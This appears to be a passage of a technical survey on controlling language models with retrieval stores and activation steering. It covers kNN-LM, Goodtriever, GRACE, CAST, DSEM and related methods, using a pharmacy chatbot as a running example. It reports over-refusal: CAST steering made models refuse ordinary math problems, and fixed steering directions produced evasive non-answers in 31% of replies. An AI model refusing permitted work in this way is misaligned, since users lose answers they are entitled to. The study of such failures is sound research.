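In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues obtained large gains with a 247-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They built the store from the same text. Retrieving 1,024 neighbours per token lowered perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding the neural cache, which looks up recent activations from the text being processed, lowered it further to 15.79.

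Two further experiments tested whether a store can replace training. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. With a store of 3 billion tokens it reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17. In the other experiment, a model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. A store built from books lowered this to 20.47, with λ at 0.65 instead of 0.25. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the store achieved a little over 60% of that improvement without any training on books.

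The gains are smaller for stronger models. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a store of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 9.70 to 9.32 for the newer Llama-3-8B. A store of mathematics textbooks raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity on the same text to 10.37. These models are small and old by now, and the trend gives little reason to expect that a store of general text would greatly improve a current model's predictions.

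### Where the gain comes from

Surprisingly, a store helps even when it holds only text the model has already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) starts by comparing the store with the model's output layer. The two work similarly, but the store has thousands of vectors per word instead of one. They also use different activations, since kNN-LM takes its keys from just before the network's last feed-forward step and the output layer reads the result of that step.

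To separate these factors, they trained a second output layer in place of the store. This layer had only one vector per word and read the activation that lookup would have used. Mixing its predictions with the model's lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the full store. More than half of the gain therefore came from combining predictions made at two points in the network and needed no stored examples. An operator who tries to control the model by editing entries can change only what the entries contribute.

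Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search and rough distances gave better predictions than exact ones, possibly because they stop the lookup from fitting the training text too closely. But in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, computing distances from full-precision keys improved predictions, lowering perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06.

A fixed λ leaves much of the store's possible benefit unused. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, perplexity would fall from 19.10 to 14.08 if an oracle chose the better of the two predictions for each word. No real gate can match this, because the oracle's choice depends on the correct word, but a gate can estimate when retrieval is likely to help. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (Drozdov, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorted queries into 32 equal groups by their similarity to the nearest entry and tuned a separate λ for each group. Most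 of the benefit of retrieval came from the groups with the closest matches. The gate lowered perplexity from the original 16.12 to 15.50 with almost no extra computation.

Some of those close matches were near-copies. Drozdov and colleagues deleted from the store every passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text, along with the text around it. Perplexity with retrieval rose from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 for the model alone, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. After the deletions, the gate made almost no difference. On books, retrieval lowered perplexity from 50.95 to 43.93 before the same deletions and to 44.97 after them, so most of the gain did not depend on long shared phrases.

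This suggests that a store of staff replies would help the pharmacy chain most where replies repeat standard wording, such as the refund policy. It would help less with questions that staff had never answered in similar words.

### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues examined individual predictions and concluded that the method helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. This is plausible because a store can keep a single example that training would blur. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this quantitatively and found the opposite for rare words themselves.

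They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test set contained many rare tokens, and used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Retrieval still lowered overall perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68, but the improvement came from frequent tokens. The mixture is a weighted average, so it raises a token's probability only if $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{LM}}$. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, $p_{\text{kNN}}$ was lower than $p_{\text{LM}}$ on average, and the difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not reverse this.

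The main problem was that the search usually retrieved no neighbour with the rare word as its value, so the word's $p_{\text{kNN}}$ was zero. The keys for a rare word lay far apart, with the keys of other words among them. Compressing the keys to save memory also distorted those of rare words more than those of other words. Hubs, which are entries that appear in very many neighbour lists, might add to the problem, but Nishida and colleagues did not measure them.

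A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. For GPT-2 XL on relative clauses, retrieval raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.70 with rare words and from 0.89 to 0.95 with common ones. On subject-verb agreement, it raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 with rare words and left accuracy with common words almost unchanged.

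The two results are compatible if they concern different words. Nishida and colleagues measured the probability of the rare word itself. In a grammar test, the sentence may contain a rare noun while the answer depends on a common word such as "is" or "are". Liu and Kim found that retrieved examples helped mainly when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence, and that examples similar only in meaning mostly did not help. A store may therefore help a model write a grammatical sentence about an unusual medicine but fail to supply the medicine's name.

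### Generated text and reasoning

Perplexity tests use text that someone else wrote, whereas in use the model writes the text and each query depends on words the system has just chosen. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested retrieval during generation with a small GPT-2 model. Retrieval had lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150.

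Retrieval did not improve the text. MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with one way of sampling words and fell from 0.807 to 0.793 with another. The names of people and places matched those in the real continuation no more often with retrieval than without it. Three professional editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's continuation in 51% of cases. They often found the choice hard, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, so this comparison could not have detected a small difference.

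Wang, Song and colleagues offer two explanations. First, retrieval raised the probability of the correct word for only 42% of tokens and lowered it for the other 58%. Perplexity can still fall because it averages the logarithms of these probabilities. If the probability doubles for 42 tokens in 100 and drops by a quarter for the other 58, the largest drop possible when mixing with λ = 0.25, perplexity falls by about 12%. But a reader sees every word, including the 58 for which the prediction became slightly worse.

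Second, the neighbour distribution became uncertain faster than the model's own prediction as the generated text grew longer. This is probably because the store holds activations from human writing, while the queries increasingly come from machine writing. The system's own output causes this distribution shift, so it can occur even if the customer's message closely resembles the stored examples.

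Geng and colleagues found a similar gap on question answering and reasoning. Retrieval gave small, uneven gains on tasks such as classifying a review's sentiment, where matching patterns is often enough, but it lowered accuracy on most reasoning tasks. With the general store, Llama-2-7B fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 41.8% to 38.3% on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions. When they tuned λ on two of the question-answering tasks, the best value was close to zero.

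Better search would fix only some of the errors. In one experiment, the correct answer was guaranteed to be among the neighbours. Llama-3-8B's accuracy then rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several passages. One example shows how the system can still go wrong. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. Retrieval found a passage in which "supermarket giant" came just before "Asda". This passage matched the kind of word that should come next but not the question, and the combined system answered Asda.

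Better word prediction is useful for some purposes. *kNNProxy* (2026), for example, uses lookup to bring one model's next-word probabilities closer to those of a stronger model, which helps detect machine-written text. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a store can improve it without changing any behaviour that an operator dislikes. To control behaviour, the store's entries have to distinguish what the model should write from what it should not.

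### Goodtriever: one store to follow and one to avoid

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *GOODTRIEVER*, built such a system to reduce toxic language. It has two stores, one filled from comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, and the other from comments that none had. At each token, the program searches both and combines the results with the model's prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p^{+}_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)}{p^{-}_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

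where $p^{+}$ comes from the non-toxic store, $p^{-}$ from the toxic one, and α sets the strength. A word becomes more likely if it is more typical of the non-toxic comments, and less likely if it is more typical of the toxic ones. Words that are equally common in both stay at the same relative probability, so whatever the two stores share largely cancels out.

The formula can suppress a word far more strongly than kNN-LM's mixture can. In the earlier example of a reply that begins "In that case you should", the model gave "take" a probability of 0.6 and "ask" 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for all other words. Suppose a store of approved replies gives "take" 0.1 and "ask" 0.6, a store of forbidden replies gives "take" 0.6 and "ask" 0.1, and each other word has the same probability in both stores. With α = 1, "take" falls to 0.10 and "ask" rises to 0.60. With α = 2, the value used in most of Pozzobon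 and colleagues' tests, "take" falls to 0.004 and "ask" rises to 0.92.

Dividing by a probability also makes the method fragile. If a word is missing from the neighbours in one store, the fraction is zero or infinite, so a working system has to replace the zero with a small number. Too few neighbours can ruin the text. With 1,024 toxic neighbours and only one non-toxic neighbour, perplexity was about 2,000, compared with about 30 with 1,024 of each. As a further safeguard, the system first discards words to which the model assigns very low probability, so the stores only affect the choice among plausible continuations.

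The main test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated every continuation. The main measure was the highest score among the 25, averaged over the prompts. For GPT-2 large, this average fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 25% to 4%. Fluency got slightly worse, with perplexity under a larger model rising from 24.66 to 27.11.

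DExperts is the most informative comparison. It fine-tunes two extra models, one on toxic and one on non-toxic text, and combines their predictions with the same formula. DExperts scored 0.21 for toxicity and 27.15 for perplexity, so lookup did about as well as training. Lookup took 43% less time because DExperts runs three models for each token, but lookup was still 77% slower than plain GPT-2.

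Much smaller stores with automatic labels reduced toxicity further, to 0.18. Perspective API both assigned those labels and scored the output, so part of the improvement may reflect a closer match to Perspective API's scoring rather than to people's judgments of toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues also did not test whether their method increases bias against marginalised groups.

They tested updating directly by adding toxic comments one subject at a time: politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians. Each addition contained 1,284 to 2,389 comments. The prompts were now toxic themselves, which made the task harder. The table gives the average toxicity over all five subjects after the last addition.

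| System | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 large alone | 0.63 |
| DExperts, fine-tuned on one subject after another | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever, new entries added for each subject | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on all subjects at each step | 0.37 |
| Goodtriever with its full original stores | 0.33 |

Adding entries worked nearly as well as retraining on everything and better than fine-tuning in sequence, which tends to make a model lose what it learned earlier. Goodtriever's final scores for the five subjects were all between 0.38 and 0.41, so later additions had not undone the earlier ones. This is good evidence that a store can take in new examples of a familiar kind of behaviour without training. The same flexibility allows misuse, because swapping the two stores produces a system that promotes toxic text.

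The method also worked in other languages. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested nine languages with mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. In six languages with plenty of data, native examples reduced toxicity by an average of 38% with Goodtriever and 28% with DExperts. Goodtriever's reductions ranged from 23% in Portuguese to 55% in Spanish. In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where the examples were comments translated from English, the average reductions were 31% with Goodtriever and 12% with DExperts. However, DExperts carried over better than Goodtriever to languages for which it had no examples yet. A chain that receives messages in Polish should therefore add Polish entries, translated if necessary, instead of relying on its English ones.

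Toxicity suits this kind of control because much of it consists of individual words, such as insults and slurs, whose probability can be lowered. Medical advice, by contrast, can consist entirely of harmless words, and whether a sentence is acceptable depends on the question it answers. A store of forbidden replies might lower the probability of "take two" not only in an answer about doses but also in "take two minutes to fill in the refund form". Neither Goodtriever study tested a rule that applies only to some requests.

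### Replacing the store with a trained network

Searching a large store for every token is slow. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, kept the mixture but replaced the search with a network trained to imitate it. They first built an ordinary kNN-LM store and computed the neighbour distribution for every position in the corpus, leaving out the position's own entry. They then trained a network of 1 billion parameters, which takes the model's activation as input and outputs a probability for every word. The training loss was

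$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, p_{\text{MLP}}) + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log p_{\text{MLP}}(w)\right),$$

with α = 0.4. The first term penalises differences from the neighbour distribution, and the second penalises a low probability for the word $w$ that actually came next. After training, the system mixes the network's output with the model's by means of λ and no longer needs the store.

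MLP Memory, which imitates kNN-LM, raised Mistral-7B's average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.1 to 36.1, compared with 32.6 for kNN-LM and 33.4 for text retrieved into the prompt. It also produced its first token 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. The accuracy comparison was not quite even, because Wei and colleagues tuned λ for each task with MLP Memory but fixed it at 0.1 for kNN-LM. They also report that MLP Memory reduces hallucinations by up to 10 points, but the test behind this figure measures how well a model recognises false statements, not how often it makes them.

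The same group later used a full transformer as the imitator. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one with 6.9 billion parameters on neighbour distributions from a store of 207 billion tokens. Combining it with Pythia-410M raised the smaller model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, just above Pythia-12B's 37.24. But the imitator started from the weights of Pythia-6.9B, already a capable language model, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from imitating lookup.

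Replacing the stored entries with a network may be worthwhile for word prediction, since Wei and colleagues estimate that the network takes 4 gigabytes, while a store of 5 billion tokens takes 40 terabytes. But the replacement removes most of the reasons to use a store for control. The network returns a distribution but no neighbours, so an operator can't look up which examples led to a bad reply. It also doesn't return the distance to the nearest example, so an operator can't use a gate like the one Drozdov and colleagues used, which relies on that distance.

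An operator can still replace the whole network, and the 2026 system has separate ones for biology, law and finance. Smaller corrections are harder. If the pharmacy chain decides to allow advice on sunscreen, it has to correct the original store, recompute the neighbour distributions and retrain the network. Keeping the old store for investigations would only partly help, because the network may have learned something different from what the lookup would have returned.

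## Benchmark tests of lookup that changes activations

Changing an activation can affect a whole reply, so this method suits rules that depend on what a request means, such as the pharmacy's ban on medical advice. For the same reason, a wrong match may do more damage than in a system that only adjusts next-word probabilities.

### GRACE: corrections with a radius

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a store for fixing a model's mistakes one at a time while it is in use. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that enters a chosen layer when the model processes the input it got wrong. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output, and the radius sets how close a later query must be to the key to trigger the replacement.

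For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value, which later layers then use. Otherwise it leaves the layer's output unchanged. When the model generates text, GRACE replaces only the activation of the prompt's last token.

GRACE learns each value by starting with a random vector and adjusting it over 100 steps of gradient descent so that the model gives the right answer. The model's own weights stay fixed, but an operator can't write a value by hand or read what it means.

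If a new mistake lies far from every key, GRACE adds an entry with a standard radius, say 1. Suppose the first mistake creates entry A this way. A second mistake has the same correct answer and lies 1.6 from A's key. A new region of radius 1 would overlap A's, so GRACE expands A's radius to 2 instead of adding an entry. A third mistake has a different correct answer and lies 1.2 from A's key. GRACE splits the region by cutting A's radius to 0.6, half that distance, and adding entry B with the same radius.

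Expanding keeps the store small, but in this example a correction gets lost. The second mistake has no entry of its own, and it now lies outside A's radius, at a distance of 1.6 from A. The model will make that mistake again, or give B's answer if the query falls within B's radius.

The original tests used models that are tiny by today's standards. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. The model's score on the corrected questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while its score on ordinary test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on one mistake after another reached 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the ordinary ones. GRACE needed 137 entries for the 1,000 corrections because many of them shared an answer. It needed 1,341 entries to replace 1,392 false sentences in biographies, each with its own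 correct sentence.

In another experiment, GRACE corrected a classifier trained on older US Supreme Court cases, after the categories of the court's documents had shifted over the years. GRACE retained 82% of its corrections, but accuracy on the older documents fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The corrections therefore affected inputs that the classifier had handled well, even though its weights never changed.

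GRACE also corrects each answer in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last pandemic. If the pharmacy corrected the model's answer about its return period from 14 days to 30, the model might still refuse a 20-day-old parcel.

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) found much weaker results in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, where they corrected mistakes by four models that answer questions about medical scans. The models wrote their answers freely, which gives lower scores than tests that supply part of the correct answer. The study compared GRACE with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and with BalancEdit, a store similar to GRACE that sets each radius from two reference inputs: a rewording of the question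 and a black image. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after a sequence of corrections.

| Test | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected question answered correctly | 0.33–0.54 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.58–0.98 |
| Correction carries over to rewordings | 0.15–0.39 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Correction carries over when the scan shows other findings too | 0.06–0.26 | 0.22–0.31 | 0.34–0.68 |
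| Other questions about the same scan still answered correctly | 0.33–0.67 | 0.55–0.77 | 0.03–0.11 |

LoRA made most of the corrections but ruined nearly all of the model's other answers about the same scan. The two stores did less damage but made fewer corrections. This test doesn't exactly repeat the original test of GRACE, because Zhu and colleagues describe a version that stores modified layer weights instead of single vectors.

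They trace the problem to the activations of these models, which all point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between random pairs. A radius small enough to exclude other findings may therefore also exclude rewordings of the corrected question. With BalancEdit, corrections rarely applied when the radius was too small, and entries that belonged to different findings merged when it was too large. The best radius also varied a lot between models, so an operator who replaces the model has to recalibrate the radius.

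In one of their cases, a false match made the edited model misread a healthy scan. BalancEdit had corrected the model's reading of a patient's earlier scan, which showed consolidation, a sign of lung disease. The patient's follow-up scan three months later was healthy. The model read it correctly before the edit but reported consolidation afterward.

### CAST: one learned condition

While GRACE gives every key its own region, Lee and colleagues' CAST learns a single condition for a whole category of prompts and adds a refusal vector when a prompt meets it. CAST came before methods that retrieve many vectors, and it shows what a single summary of the examples can do.

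To learn the condition, the operator runs the model on prompts that belong to the category and on prompts that don't, and averages each prompt's activations over its tokens. After subtracting the overall average, the operator takes the direction along which the prompts differ most, called the first principal component. This is the condition vector $c$. For a new activation $h$, CAST measures the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection onto $c$, which simplifies to

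$$s = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}.$$

The system adds the refusal vector if $s$ falls on the chosen side of a threshold. A search over the training prompts selects the threshold, the side and the layer. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that flattens large values. Because the formula takes an absolute value, an activation that points directly away from $c$ gets the same score as one that points along it.

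One test used a condition for harmful requests trained on 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. On new prompts, Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding more training prompts soon stopped helping.

An operator can combine conditions, for example by refusing any prompt that meets the condition for legal opinions or the one for health consultations. An operator can also reverse a condition, so that the model answers only one category and refuses everything else. Reversal worked better for categories that differ clearly in meaning from the rest. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions. This is a concern for the pharmacy, because refund questions and dosage questions are often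 about the same tablets.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, a kind of prompt that CAST's single condition wasn't designed for. For Llama-3.1-8B, the condition put most math problems on the harmful side of its threshold, so CAST steered the model to refuse them.

Keeping the individual examples can help. Valentino and colleagues compared CAST with K-CAST, their nearest-neighbour version of it, on a task that requires judging whether arguments are logically valid. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, K-CAST was significantly more effective and raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. On a Qwen model of the same size, the two methods had similar effects.

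### DSEM: vectors from paired examples

K-CAST looks up only the sign of the steering. Dynamic Steering with Episodic Memory (DSEM), from Do and colleagues, looks up the vector itself and updates it as the model writes. It needs pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence $x$ and a polite version $y$. For each pair it stores the difference between their activations at every layer:

$$v = h(y) - h(x).$$

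The pharmacy could pair replies that give a dose with replies that refer the customer to a pharmacist. DSEM takes progressively longer chunks of each target text, all starting at the beginning. With a chunk length of 4, the first chunk contains the first 4 tokens, the second contains the first 8, and so on. DSEM stores each chunk in its own entry with the source text, its activation and the vector $v$.

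Lookup has two stages. The first finds the stored source texts most similar to the input. DSEM ranks them once by cosine distance between activations and once by BM25, a standard measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It then adds up

$$\frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{activation}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{words}}},$$

where each $r$ is a rank. A text that comes third in both rankings scores 0.0317 and beats one that comes first and tenth, which scores 0.0307.

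The second stage compares what the model has written so far with the chunks of the retrieved examples, using only BM25. DSEM averages the vectors attached to the best-matching chunks, generates the next few tokens, and repeats the search. Because all chunks from one example carry the same vector, the second stage can change how much each retrieved example counts but can't find a vector made for the middle of a sentence.

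Do and colleagues explain that DSEM starts with the average over the retrieved sentences, because there is no generated text to compare before the first token, and uses chunks afterwards. Their Equation 3 and pseudocode have these two cases swapped. The explanation in the text must be the intended version. If the experiments ran the swapped version, the chunk search would have had no effect after the first step.

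DSEM then mixes the retrieved average with a global vector, the direction that best captures the differences across all stored pairs:

$$v_{\text{steer}} = (1-\delta)\,v_{\text{memory}} + \delta\,v_{\text{global}}.$$

It adds a multiple of the result to every layer. The weight δ is meant to reflect uncertainty about the retrieved vectors, so that the system falls back on the global vector when the store has no good match.

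### DSEM's uncertainty weight

If the input is already in the store, δ is 0. Otherwise DSEM calculates it from the cosine distances $d$ between the input and the retrieved sentences:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{mean}(d) - \min(d)}{\max(d) - \min(d)}.$$

This formula depends on how the distances are spread, not on how large they are. Three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5, and so do three at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The system relies on the retrieved vectors equally in both cases, although in the second the store contains nothing similar to the input.

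The weight can even be larger for the worse match. Neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 give δ = 0.67, while neighbours at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 give δ = 0.33 and so get twice as much weight.

With K neighbours at unequal distances, δ always lies between 1/K and 1 − 1/K, so with five neighbours the retrieved vectors get at least 20% of the weight, however irrelevant they are. With two neighbours δ is always 0.5, and with one the formula divides zero by zero.

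A weight based on closeness would avoid these problems. The trust weight Biau and Boyer use, the average of $\exp(-d^2)$, would be 0.95 for the neighbours at 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.53 for those at 0.7 to 0.9. But a better δ still wouldn't make DSEM safe for unrelated inputs, because DSEM's only alternative to the retrieved vectors is another steering vector. If a customer asks about parking, DSEM can't leave the activation unchanged, whereas Jumle's gate and the one in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* can.

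### DSEM's results

Do and colleagues tested DSEM on rewriting tasks, including making toxic sentences neutral while keeping their meaning and making informal sentences formal. Automatic classifiers judged the results. The baselines included two other steering methods, in-context vectors (ICV) and SaDI. ICV adds only the global vector, whatever the input, while SaDI changes only the elements of the activation that it identifies as most influential. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs (lower is better) and the percentage of formal outputs on sentences about family (higher is better). In cells with two numbers, the first is for 10 stored examples and the second for 100.

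| Method | Llama-2-7B, toxic | Llama-2-7B, formal | Gemma-2-9B, toxic | Gemma-2-9B, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 39.0 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 28.7 |
| 10 random examples in the prompt | 25.9 | 51.6 | 14.0 | 83.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.7 / 47.1 | 50.8 / 34.1 | 82.7 / 61.3 | 7.3 / 5.3 |
| SaDI | 28.1 / 17.9 | 53.7 / 52.9 | 78.3 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 7.7 |
| ICV | 24.9 / 18.4 | 50.3 / 69.4 | 6.7 / 5.7 | 51.8 / 85.4 |
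| DSEM | 21.4 / 15.7 | 66.0 / 85.0 | 5.6 / 4.3 | 96.4 / 97.8 |

On Llama, DSEM had the best score on every measure with 10 and 100 examples. On informal sentences about music, it made 76.4% of outputs formal with 10 examples and 83.6% with 100, compared with 66.8% and 55.7% for ICV. The advantage was less consistent on other models. With 10 examples on Llama-2-13B, for instance, DSEM left 19.9% of outputs toxic, compared with 17.3% for SaDI.

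The classifiers missed some of the baselines' failures. On Gemma, ICV often produced strings such as "to to to to", which count as non-toxic because they mean nothing. Another language model also compared the outputs of DSEM and ICV directly. On the toxicity and formality tasks, it preferred DSEM's in 88% to 91% of cases on Gemma and in 50% to 58% on the other three models, apart from one result of 72%. So DSEM's advantage on these tasks was clearest on the model where ICV, its main competitor, often produced meaningless text. On the task of rewriting modern English in the style of Shakespeare, the same judge preferred DSEM's outputs in only 55% of cases on Gemma, but in 67% on Llama.

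It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from lookup. With 10 examples, DSEM retrieved five to nine of them for each input on Llama-2-7B and Gemma, which is close to averaging the whole store. In that setting on Llama, the global vector alone made 50.3% of the family sentences formal, the retrieved vectors alone 63.8%, and the mixture 66.0%. The 13.5-point difference between the first two may come largely from using an average instead of a principal component. The experiments with 100 examples test retrieval better, since DSEM used only 9 or 15 of them. But Do and colleagues don't report results for a plain average of all 100 vectors.

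Updating the vector during generation seems to matter little on Gemma. The share of formal outputs on sentences about family stayed between 96.4% and 97.7% as the chunk length went from 2 tokens to 32, which may cover a whole sentence. On Llama, shorter chunks worked better for sentences about music and longer ones for sentences about family.

The prompt baseline used randomly chosen examples, so the tests don't show whether DSEM beats placing the nearest examples in the prompt as text. Every input in the rewriting tasks needed the same kind of change, so those tasks also didn't measure whether DSEM leaves an input alone when it should. The pharmacy's system has to do this with most messages.

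### IDEEA: a few directions instead of many entries

*IDEEA* works on attention heads, the parallel units of each layer's attention step, and selects those where a simple classifier best separates good examples from bad ones. For each head, it sorts the activations of the good examples into two to six clusters and does the same with the bad examples. It pairs every bad cluster with a good one so that the directions between paired clusters are as similar as possible. It stores these directions and the average of each cluster, rather than the individual examples.

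The system uses the current activation to choose which direction to add at each token. One version adds the direction attached to the nearest cluster centre. The other, called min-perp, adds the direction most closely aligned with the activation. Both versions steer every input, so neither has a gate.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers that are both true and informative, because a model could do well on truth alone by declining to answer. Across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, min-perp raised this score by an average of 34.2% and the nearest-cluster version by 28.5%, compared with 17.4% for SEA, the best method that treats all inputs alike.

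This average depends heavily on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, whose score rose from 0.279 to 0.572 with min-perp and fell slightly with SEA. Without that model, the average gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Choosing a direction for each input therefore helped some models a great deal but was not better for every model.

When the researchers dropped the fixed pairing and let each input select its own nearest good and bad clusters, the score fell below that of the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of good and bad clusters differ lowered it further. More freedom to adapt to the input doesn't always help when the clusters come from a small, noisy sample.

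Fixed directions led to more refusals, which matters for a customer service model. On Llama-2-7B, a common method that adds one average direction at selected heads produced refusals such as "I have no comment" in 31% of answers, compared with 8% for min-perp. Such refusals count as true, so a direction meant to make the model truthful can easily make it refuse instead.

A plain instruction was sometimes stronger than any of the steering methods. In a game where Llama-3-8B divided payoffs between itself and a partner, the nearest-cluster version strengthened four social traits by an average of 292%. A system prompt that named the desired personality achieved 272%, and one that also described how such a person decides achieved 460%. *IDEEA* treats the last prompt as an artificial upper bound because it tells the model the criteria. But an operator who can state the criteria that clearly would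 probably put them in the prompt.

### Neural Procedural Memory: vectors from past attempts

Zhao and colleagues store two kinds of activation pairs from records of an agent's past attempts at tasks. The first kind contrasts a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task. The second contrasts the useful steps in a failed attempt with the bad ones, which repeat the previous command or cause an error message. Pairs of the second kind can be made even when the agent never succeeded.

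For each new task, a text retriever finds the most similar past tasks by comparing their text rather than their activations. The system combines the activation pairs stored for those tasks into one vector, the main direction in which the better activations differ from the worse ones. It adds this vector at every token until the task ends. The tests covered household tasks, online shopping, science experiments and simple navigation, and the table gives average scores over the four.

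| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| Fixed average vector | 24.71 | 26.04 | 31.89 |
| Retrieved vectors | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Retrieved vectors and written workflows | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

Retrieved vectors beat the fixed vector by 4 to 5 points on all three models. This is fairly good evidence for retrieval, although the two methods also calculate their vectors differently. Written workflows, which describe the steps in words, scored higher than retrieved vectors, and adding retrieved vectors to them produced the highest scores.

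The number of retrieved examples affects what the combined vector preserves. As Zhao and colleagues combined more pairs, the components linked to general habits, such as exploring, kept growing. Components linked to specific skills, such as placing an object, grew at first but then shrank because pairs from unrelated tasks interfered with them. The same problem applies to other stores. An average over the pharmacy's whole store might preserve a general tendency to be cautious but lose the difference between doses and refunds.

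The method applies the same vector from the first action to the last, even if the agent needs to search at the start and stop searching later. It also can't recognise a mistaken step that neither repeated a command nor caused an error.

### Memory Inception: stored attention keys and values

Attention normally uses keys and values computed from the current conversation. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead get them by running the model on a separate reminder text. They store the keys and values from a few selected layers and make them available during later conversations. The reminder never appears in the transcript.

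No separate search or gate is needed, because the model's own attention does the matching. Let $s_m$ be the match between an attention head's query and the $m$-th of the $M$ stored keys. The reminder's overall score is

$$\beta = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m}\right) + c,$$

where the operator can raise $c$ to strengthen the reminder. The conversation gets a score in the same way, and a softmax turns the two scores into shares of the head's output. If the conversation scores 2 and the reminder 1, the reminder gets 27%. Raising $c$ by 1 increases this to 50%. The share changes with every token and can become very small, but it never reaches zero.

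The version for Qwen3-30B, one of the two main models, saves computation by setting the conversation's score to zero. The reminder's share then depends only on how well the reminder matches the query, even if something in the conversation matches better.

Stored reminders had mixed results compared with ordinary prompting. On university physics problems, Qwen3-30B scored 73.9% without guidance, 75.4% with advice in the prompt and 76.9% with the same kind of advice as a stored reminder. On a set of applied math problems, it scored 61.0% without guidance, 67.3% with advice in the prompt and 63.8% with a stored reminder. Stored reminders beat a fixed steering vector in all four personality tests but beat prompting in only two.

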